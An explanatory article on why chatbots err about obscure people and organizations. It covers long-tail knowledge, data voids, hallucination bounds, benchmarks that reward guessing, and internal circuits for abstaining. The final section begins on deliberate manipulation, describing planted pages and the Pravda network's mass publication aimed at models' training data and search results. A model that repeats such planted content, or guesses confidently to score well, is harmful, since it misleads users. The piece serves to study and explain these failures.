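# How language models answer questions about obscure people and organizations, and how the gaps are exploited

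## Obscure names, data voids and how a chatbot answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue a text. Many of the factual questions people ask them are about famous subjects, which have thousands of web pages. Others are about a dentist, a village, a young software company or a food supplement, which may have only a handful of pages or none. When asked about one of these, a chatbot may decline to answer, invent something, or repeat whatever a web search turned up.

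A low-information entity is a person, organization, product, place or event with little reliable text about it. A hoax supplement with forty promotional pages still qualifies, because those pages are not reliable.

Most obscure people and organizations belong to what researchers call the long tail. When the names in a body of text are ranked by how often they appear, a few at the top account for a large share of the mentions, while a very large number at the bottom appear only once or twice each. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase for information that appears on the web rarely or only once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviewed the field and found no agreed definition. Some researchers count occurrences, while others mean the languages, regions and histories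 that the web covers badly.

### Measuring obscurity

The most direct measure of obscurity is a count of mentions in a model's training text. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as Dante and Florence for Dante's birthplace. Counting either name alone worked worse, and when the pair appeared together fewer than five times, the single-name count no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. This makes sense because a text can mention someone often without giving the detail in question. The paired count is still rough. Of 300 matching documents that the researchers read, a third contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

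Few companies publish their training text, so researchers often use Wikipedia page views instead. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly views as an easy way to estimate how much the web discusses a subject. The drawback for obscure subjects is that a person without a Wikipedia article has no page views to count.

Even among people who have an article, page views and mentions in training data are only weakly related for the most obscure names. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares the two measures using the full training corpus published by the makers of the OLMo models, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, the rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.755, where 1 means the same order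 and 0 means no relation. Among the least-mentioned half it averaged 0.10, and for people it was 0.003. The drop is partly statistical, because the sample contained only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned names, which raises the overall figure, and correlations within a narrow range tend to look weak. Still, page views can separate a celebrity from an unknown but are of little use for ranking unknowns against each other.

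Other substitutes are no better. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities occur in Wikidata, the fact database linked to Wikipedia, and how often they occur in an open training corpus. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.34 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

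None of these figures counts independent sources, which would be the most useful information for a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. Ten websites that carry the same press release can add ten mentions to a corpus, but they are still only one source. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how often models make things up, comes closer because its combined score includes the number of outside databases with an entry for the entity. Databases also copy from one another, so this is at best a partial fix.

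### Stored knowledge and web search

A chatbot can reach an answer by two routes, one of which is stored knowledge, meaning what the model can state from training alone. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine which word it produces next. The model does not keep the training documents to consult, so it has no source to point to when it answers from stored knowledge. Badhe and colleagues explain that models handle rare facts poorly because a fact's expected effect on the parameters is proportional to how often it appears in training, and because later training on more common material can overwrite it.

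The other route is web search, in which the model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, receives pages, and writes an answer from them, sometimes after several rounds. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the model can treat a page the search returns. It may use the content without linking to the page, use the content and link to the page, link to the page without using the content, or leave the page out. When the model uses a page without linking to it, the answer doesn't show readers where the claim came from.

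(*When Not to Trust Language Models* calls the two kinds of knowledge parametric and non-parametric, terms that recur throughout the technical literature.)

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support. A model that accurately repeats a false web page has therefore made an error but has not hallucinated, and fixing one problem may not help with the other. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the information is missing or uncertain. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. A poorly calibrated model can still be right most of the time if people mostly ask about well-known things.

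### An invented example

Suppose Orla Fenwick runs the Saltmarsh Reading Fund, a charity with two employees. Three web pages mention her. The charity's staff page gives her title and says she used to be a librarian. A local newspaper story about a book drive quotes her and takes its description of her from the charity's press release. The third page is from a business directory that generates an entry for every registered organization. Its entry relies on an old filing, so it still lists her predecessor as director and Fenwick as treasurer.

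A donor asks a chatbot who Fenwick is and what she did before. Two pages describe her earlier career, but they count as only one source because the newspaper got its account from the charity.

A model answering from stored knowledge may never have seen the three pages in its training text, because they are too recent or because the program that collected the text missed them. If the text did include them, they contributed a few dozen words among trillions, and the model may retain nothing usable about Fenwick. It does retain the general pattern that people who run reading charities have often been teachers, so "a former primary school teacher" is a likely but false continuation. Badhe and colleagues give a similar case in which a model asked about someone born in 18th-century France may favor "peasant", the common answer, over the facts of that person's life.

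This route can also fail when two people share a name. If a better-known Orla Fenwick rows for her country, the model may attribute her sporting career to the charity director. The model may also abstain when it could have answered. Badhe and colleagues report that training on human ratings can teach models to hedge on obscure questions, which prevents some false statements but also suppresses some true ones. For the donor, though, "I have no reliable information about this person" would be a good answer.

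With web search, the model has far more to draw on, and errors arise at different points. A search for the name alone may return pages about the rower. Adding the charity to the query should find the right pages, but if the model relies on the directory, it will repeat the outdated listing of Fenwick as treasurer. It might also try to reconcile the sources by writing that she "became director when her predecessor retired". No page mentions a retirement or any other reason for the change, so this is a hallucination despite the search. Even a correct answer may omit that the account of her career comes from her own organization.

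Someone with a grudge then publishes a fourth page, an article claiming that the fund is under investigation. This is a planted page, one that somebody publishes to change search results or a model's answers. It competes with only three thin pages, while a similar article about a national charity would compete with years of news coverage, audited accounts and an encyclopedia entry.

### Where the term "data void" comes from

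People who studied search engines described this weakness before chatbots were in wide use. In 2016 the researcher danah boyd was reading forums where people discussed how to dominate Google's results for rarely used terms. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the same tactic. She recounts this in *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), published by the research institute Data & Society. Golebiewski coined the term "data void" in May 2018, and Data & Society published the pair's first report on the subject that month. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applied the term to searches for which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

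Their first example, a harmless one, was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each showed a count of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the front page was mostly entries that weather, property and telephone-directory sites generate for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for it. Golebiewski and boyd judged that a new website with the town's name and a little search engine optimization (adjusting a page so that it ranks higher) could reach the front page fairly easily. Fenwick's charity is in the same position.

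The 2018 report sorted data voids into three types, one of which involved no manipulator. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of pictures of white men because of who holds such jobs, how photo agencies label their stock and what searchers click. The second edition, *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), came out in October 2019 and described five types.

Breaking news opens a data void when many people suddenly search for a name that almost nobody had searched for before. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, a loose network of people flooded Twitter and Reddit with posts linking the killer to the left-wing Antifa movement. They knew that search engines rank posts from those sites highly when little else is available. Newsweek then covered the rumor under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders"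 and ended by attributing the claim to far-right media. Search results cut off the attribution, as Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators spread after preparing the pages people will find when they search for them. The report's example is "crisis actors", the label that conspiracy theorists gave to survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) point out in *The spike and the long tail* that the phrase already had an innocent meaning, actors who play victims in emergency drills, so only this use of it was new. It reached a mass audience in 2018, when CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Viewers searched for the phrase and found years of conspiracy material.

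Outdated terms are ones that people still search for but publishers have largely stopped using. Search engines favor fresh pages, so those who still write about the term rank higher. Guerra and colleagues repeat the report's example, in which content about "social justice" shifted from activists and institutions toward opponents who mocked "social justice warriors".

A concept is fragmented when near-synonyms lead to separate bodies of text. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different clusters of pages on the same scandal, with different political slants. Problematic queries, the remaining type, contain a disturbing or false premise. A search for "Did the Holocaust happen?" once returned pages by Holocaust deniers, because reputable historians had seldom written pages that matched the question.

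Golebiewski and boyd thought search engines could deal with problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than with strategic new terms or breaking news. The boundaries between the types are loose. One example is "black on white crime", a search that the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 named as a turning point. The 2018 report classes it as a problematic query, but Guerra and colleagues, who later tested all five types on chatbots, class it as a strategic new term.

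The list has a larger gap for ordinary obscure names because it deals mainly with wording that somebody can exploit, and many poor results involve no exploitation. *Searching for Representation* (2021) audited Google searches for members of the US Congress and found misleading results that did not fit neatly into any of the five types. In one search for the representative of a postal code, the top result was a job posting. The researchers checked by hand for signs that anyone was working against particular members or parties and found none.

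Golebiewski and boyd also argued that a data void is generally not a liability until something drives up searches for the term. That is reasonable if the worry is mass persuasion, but Fenwick can lose a grant because one person looked her up once.

### What a list of links shows

A traditional results page for Fenwick's name would list the charity's own site, one local story and a directory entry in boilerplate prose, followed by links about other Fenwicks. Without clicking on anything, the donor could see from the addresses who published each page, and from the abrupt shift to irrelevant links that the search had run out of material. Guerra and colleagues make this point about data voids in general: readers can see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable outlet among them, on a results page but not in a written answer.

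The chatbot might answer in two smooth sentences with three small links. The links can make the answer more misleading, because three citations look like three confirmations. The layout doesn't show that two of the pages repeat the charity's own account and the third is out of date. The answer also has the same format and tone as one about a head of state, so readers can't tell from its style that it rests on weaker sources.

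The search results page has weaknesses too. On Bing, users go past the first page for fewer than 3% of queries, and EC and colleagues cite research showing that most people take a high rank as a sign of credibility. According to boyd, search engines of the time never told users that there was not enough information and instead returned whatever they could find.

Google later added warning banners for searches with low-quality, poorly matching or fast-changing results. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries shared on social media, in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, and nearly all of those banners were for poor matches. The banner for low-quality results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round and on none in the last, although the quality of the results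 had barely changed. The researchers' classifier flagged 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had.

Readers who looked carefully could find clues in a list of links, but they rarely got an explicit warning. A chatbot could in principle give one, such as "the only account of her career comes from her own charity".

### Nonexistent, barely documented, badly documented

The phrase "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" covers three situations that call for different answers.

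Sometimes the entity does not exist. Guerra and colleagues give the example of "Ulvexa", a children's supplement they invented. Any description of its ingredients would be made up, so a chatbot asked about it should say that it can find no trace of such a product, and perhaps add a caution about giving it to a child.

Sometimes an entity exists but hardly anyone has written about it, as with Fenwick. A chatbot should then share the little information there is and say how limited it is, without concluding that the entity is fictitious. boyd notes that some knowledge never reaches a public, machine-readable form. For example, a charity director may be well known in a town whose newspaper archive exists only on paper.

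Sometimes there is plenty of text, but most of it comes from people with a reason to mislead. Before the press began covering "crisis actors", a search for the phrase returned many pages, nearly all of them promoting conspiracy theories. A chatbot would be wrong to say it found nothing, but summarizing the pages would spread their claims. A useful answer explains who is making those claims and what better evidence shows.

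A chatbot can't easily tell an invented supplement from a real but unrecorded person, because a search for either returns nothing. Pages about a nonexistent thing can also appear very quickly. In 2004 the organizers of a search-optimization contest announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and challenged people to reach the top of Google for it. According to Nieman Lab, competitors immediately began filling the web with the phrase. A model that searched for it a month later would have found many pages about a meaningless phrase. Similarly, a single sales page for "Ulvexa" could make the hoax look in a search like a real product that few people had reviewed.

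Researchers and companies explain these errors in three ways. Some mainly blame the model, which cannot reliably distinguish a stored fact from a plausible guess and so calls Fenwick a schoolteacher when it should decline to answer. Others emphasize deliberate exploitation, in which people publish pages to fill the gaps and a web-searching model repeats their claims. Still others see the underlying problem as a shortage of trustworthy text, which would leave even a well-calibrated model with little to tell the donor if nobody were manipulating the web. All three explanations can apply to the same wrong answer, but the first suggests training models to recognize when they lack information, the second detecting planted pages, and the third getting someone to write and publish reliable information.

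## First view: the model guesses because it cannot tell what it does not know

According to the first explanation, a chatbot calls Fenwick a schoolteacher because it learned almost nothing about her in training but learned to answer anyway. Researchers first tested this by quizzing models, and later by proving what a text predictor must get wrong and by intervening on models' internal workings.

### Accuracy on rare facts

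In late 2022, Kandpal and colleagues tested models on questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, without letting them look anything up. They compared the models' accuracy with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

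On Natural Questions, human raters who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents. This suggests that rare questions are not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions at each level of support and deleted every document that mentioned both halves of the fact, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had supported, but both versions did badly on questions that few had supported. The experiment shows that the model learned common facts from these documents and had learned very little from the handful that covered each rare fact.

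A month later, *When Not to Trust Language Models* reported the same decline when popularity was measured by page views. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made by filling templates with facts of 16 types sampled from Wikidata. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly and 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, answered 15% and 16% of those 4,000 correctly.

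Even those figures probably overstate what the models knew, because some types of question are easy to guess. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and models asked about the color of something tended to give the most common answer, such as red. Accuracy was high on questions about countries, regardless of the subject's popularity, but low on questions about occupations and film directors, where the larger models' accuracy depended heavily on popularity.

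The two studies disagree about whether bigger models would help. In PopQA, nearly all the improvement from larger models was on popular subjects, those with more than about 10,000 page views a month. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts too, but each gain required multiplying the size of the model. If their trend continued, matching human accuracy on questions with under 100 supporting documents would take an impractically large model. Their introduction estimates a quadrillion parameters and their detailed analysis over a quintillion, so either figure is only a rough guide. They didn't expect more web text to help much either, because five training collections that different teams had assembled covered the same facts in nearly the same proportions, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

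Models have improved a great deal since then. In their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%. These scores show that models far more capable than GPT-3 still lacked many specific facts. SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by how often the subjects appear in training text, so we can't tell from the scores how far the models' knowledge extends into the long tail.

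### Why a good predictor invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offered a statistical reason why a newly trained model that lacks a fact produces an invented one rather than "I don't know". The argument covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's, whereas someone who has learned arithmetic can do a sum they have never seen.

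It also covers only base models, which have learned to imitate their training text but have not yet been trained as chatbots. Kalai and Vempala call a base model calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. Training pushes models toward calibration because it rewards better predictions, and a model that gives a group of statements too much probability overall would predict better if that group were scaled down.

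Some future statements about birthdays will be about people the training text never mentioned. The share of such statements is called the missing mass. It can't be observed directly, but you can estimate it by dividing the number of statements that appear exactly once in the training text by the total number of statements there. I. J. Good published this method, which goes back to Alan Turing, in 1953.

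This works because a statement removed at random from the training text would be new to someone who had read all the others only if it had appeared once. The share of these singletons is therefore the chance that a randomly removed statement looks new, and the next statement somebody writes should be new about as often.

A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. If it only repeated birthdays from its training text, it would produce them more often than real writing does. But it cannot tell a true unseen birthday from a false one, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so almost all the probability it gives to unseen birthdays goes to false statements. On arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate should therefore be at least about as high as the singleton rate.

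### An example with 10,000 birthdays

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 2,000 are the only mention of a person's birthday, while the other 8,000 give the birthdays of 800 better-known people ten times each. The singleton rate is 2,000 divided by 10,000, or 20%.

By the Good–Turing estimate, about one in five new birthday statements would be about someone missing from the text. If a calibrated model writes 10,000 birthday statements, about 2,000 will be about such people. It will get about five of these right by luck, since there are 365 dates to choose from, and about 1,995 wrong, for an overall error rate of just under 20%.

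The 2,000 singletons are used here only to measure how much is missing. An ideal learner could memorize every one of them and still make the errors in the example, which concern other people who never appeared at all. Kandpal and colleagues found that real models also do badly on facts they have seen once or a few times, but the bound doesn't include those errors.

The 20% is also an average over everything the model writes about birthdays, including celebrities', so it greatly understates the risk for obscure people. A user who asked only about people missing from the text would get a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

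Kalai and Vempala described a calibrated program that hallucinates at about the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general. The program memorizes every fact in its training text and assigns the remaining probability to random unseen facts. They also doubted that larger collections of text would eliminate singletons. In many long-tailed collections, a constant share of entities appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and developers remove duplicate pages from training text.

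### The exact bound

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". For N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The third term allows for an unlucky sample of training examples.

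With 10,000 examples, that third term is about 0.90. Subtracting it from 0.20 leaves a negative number, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate in the example above, and 20% is only the rate one should expect. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

The 2025 paper reaches its results by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognizing them. The recognition task uses a hypothetical set of statements, half of them true and taken from real text, the other half false and picked at random. The model accepts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

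If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a fairly high probability, so it will also write it fairly often. Rejecting true statements also leads to written errors, because a calibrated model gives the statements it rates as unlikely about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones among them account for very little of that probability, since they are few and each is rated as unlikely, so the rest goes to false ones. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

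### Objections to the bound

Most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make the model's task easier. They assume that every document in the training text is true and contains at most one fact, that the world doesn't change, and that nobody asks misleading questions. Real training text contains errors, which should make hallucination more common. Kalai and Vempala concede that real-world complications might also lower the rate, for example because documents that contain several facts give a model more information to use.

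Two other assumptions matter more, and one is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. In the 2023 formula, the correction for this is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the original formula can't guarantee a 20% error rate on birthdays however much text there is. The formula suits facts with far more wrong versions, such as Kalai and Vempala's own example of who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. The 2025 version cut the correction for birthdays to 2/364.

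The other assumption is that all unseen statements look about equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without part of this assumption, the original bound weakens as the training text grows and becomes uninformative when the text is large enough. The paper derives new lower bounds to complement the original one.

The assumption works well for birthdays but not for careers. If a quarter of the people who run reading charities used to teach, a model that always guesses "teacher" will be right a quarter of the time, even if it has no information about individuals such as Fenwick. The singleton rate is therefore a better guide to hallucinated dates and amounts than to hallucinated occupations.

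The formula also cannot predict a model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), a set of experiments on the bound, considered treating it as an equation, but the coefficients changed a great deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The paper relied instead on the general relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination, which is enough to identify risky kinds of fact.

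The bound does not cover some well-known hallucinations. Models have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications appear many times on the web, in catalogs, on authors' pages and in other people's references. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent publications and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store all the real ones.

The most obvious objection is that a model can decline to answer. A model that always says "I don't know" never says anything false, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

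Such models escape the bound because they are not calibrated in the sense the proof requires. A model could recall every birthday in the example and decline whenever the person is missing from its training text. Real writing gives a date in those cases, and this difference makes δ 20% and lowers the bound to zero. The model could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. It would decline because it correctly gives each possible date a 1 in 365 chance.

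The bound therefore explains how a base model comes to invent facts, but not why a chatbot still does so after further training meant partly to stop it.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. In the birthday example, guessing on all 2,000 missing people earns about five points, while declining to answer earns none.

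"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

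With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. Suppose a model is 60% confident that Fenwick used to be a librarian. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = +0.2, so it should answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale where "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

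The *Nature* paper shows how this affects a choice between real models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on the four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

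| Model | Correct | Correct, with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 point | Same score, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy but outscored GPT-5 and Grok 4 when each wrong answer lost a point. The researchers ran the models on default settings and warn that this was not a controlled comparison.

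This is good evidence that accuracy scores favor guessers. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause chatbots to guess, because the study didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods by their effect on test scores, which is plausible. But developers can also train models to abstain whatever the tests reward, and some do. Google reports that including examples of refusals in training improved the factuality of its Gemma 2 models. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which decides for itself how to train its models.

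Another result in the *Nature* paper suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. The researchers told the models the scoring rule in advance, including penalties of three and nine points for an error. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated how often they would be right. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at both penalties, although declining every question would have given them zero.

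### How a model recognizes a name

These models could have misjudged their own knowledge because they contain no usable information about it, or because they contain that information but use it poorly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information inside two small Gemma 2 models from Google and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

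A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list into a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked for players, films, cities and songs. The clearest ones were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", with the extra letter, and to a nonexistent Beatles song about a turquoise submarine. It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

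To test whether the features affected behavior, the researchers changed them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

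The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by interfering with recall. Normally, later parts of the model carry facts associated with a name forward to the point where the answer begins. When the feature is active, those parts attend less to the name.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features using a version of the model that had not yet had chatbot training. This suggests that the model could already spot unfamiliar names, and that the training connected this ability to declining to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in one of the company's Claude models. That model declines by default, and a familiar name suppresses the default.

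These models could distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so it is too strong to say that a model has no information about the limits of its knowledge. But a model can recognize a half-familiar name without having the particular fact that someone asks for.

Suppose the training text included many race results for Orla Fenwick the rower but nothing usable about Orla Fenwick the charity director. When the donor asks what Fenwick did before she ran the charity, the model recognizes the name, and its tendency to decline is weaker as a result. It has nothing specific about her earlier career, but it still has to produce a next word, and "teacher" is a likely one. If the name had been completely new, the model might have declined.

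On this view, a little exposure to an entity could be worse than none. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that mentions of a name alone don't predict correct answers about rare facts. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test the idea because they discarded half-known entities.

### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why a model answers when its internal state already indicates that it shouldn't. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. Their questions came from three collections and included many without a valid answer. Some of these were about things nobody knows, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing.

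Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". They call the difference the margin, and a positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

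The margin did reflect whether a question had an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. The share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find which components were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. The researchers labeled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open despite pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed despite pressure to open. Together,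 these two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The components that promoted commitment to an answer tended to come in earlier layers. When a model was given an unanswerable question, support for answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer wrongly or correctly decline. Support then dropped sharply when the model declined. When it answered, the late correction was too small to cancel the earlier build-up.

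When the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components to up to three times normal strength, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the reverse effect. At ten times normal strength, these almost eliminated mistaken refusals, whereas the abstention-promoting components couldn't eliminate unsupported answers even at a thousand times.

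Removing components gave less consistent results. Removing the abstention-promoting group led to more answers, as one would expect, with models switching from declining to answering on 17.1% of questions and from answering to declining on 7.8%. But removing the commitment-promoting group also led to more answers, with models switching to answering on 31.7% of questions and to declining on only 3.4%.

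This makes the labels look doubtful. The likely reason is that the method selects components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than by which way they push. A component that does little on answerable questions and pushes strongly toward declining on unanswerable ones would count as "commitment-promoting". If some components in the group are like that, removing them weakens the push toward declining. Removing the group also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question. The picture of an early push to answer followed by a late brake is therefore too simple, although the timing and the amplification results support part of it.

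It is also unclear whether the circuit matters more than other parts of the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to decline, using only the activity of the circuit's components. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the model's own margin. A classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen components also reached only about 69%, so the circuit carries information that most components lack. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full internal state and makes no use of the circuit, averaged 79%, so there is evidently more than one way to extract information about when to decline.

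The classifier also outperformed the margin on two collections of questions it was not trained on, and in two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The results from the larger models are some evidence that the finding is not a quirk of small models, but they don't cover the leading commercial models.

A bigger gap for obscure names is that the study covers questions nobody could answer from the information given, and explicitly excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. Fenwick's earlier career is on record, even if the model never learned about it. A model might handle questions that nobody can answer differently from questions whose answers it never learned. Ferrando and colleagues tested unfamiliar names but not the competition between answering and declining, which Nguyen and colleagues tested without using unfamiliar names. Together, their results make it plausible that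 a model could have an internal signal that Fenwick is unfamiliar and still answer, but neither study shows this happening.

The *Nature* paper argues that web search does not make this problem obsolete, because some questions will remain unanswerable even with search, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A model that can search has less need to know the limits of its memory, but when a search about Fenwick returns three pages with little detail, the model still has to judge whether they are enough to support an answer.

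## Second view: the gaps are being filled on purpose

For people who consider manipulation the main danger, the most important difference is that somebody chose the claim in the planted article about Fenwick's charity, while nobody chose or gains from a model's mistaken guess that she used to teach. A phone number that a model makes up will usually reach a stranger or a dead line, but a planted number reaches the person who planted it.

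They also argue that planting a page about an obscure subject costs little, because few other pages compete with it. Better self-knowledge doesn't solve this, because a model that recognizes it has no stored knowledge of Fenwick will search for her, and the planted article then gives it a source for a false answer.

A manipulator can publish pages for a web-searching model to find, or try to get text into training data. Most documented cases rely on search, where a new page can affect answers within a day.

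### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material and take their name from the Russian word for "truth". The sites publish only copied material. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, they take it from Russian state media, government agencies and friendly influencers while appearing to be independent of one another. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

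It is hard to see which readers the sites are for, since Resilience Media describes them as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, examined 108 of the network's newer domains and subdomains. Its February 2025 report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, concludes that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models with its content. The report calls this LLM grooming, the mass publication of content meant to enter models' training data or search results.

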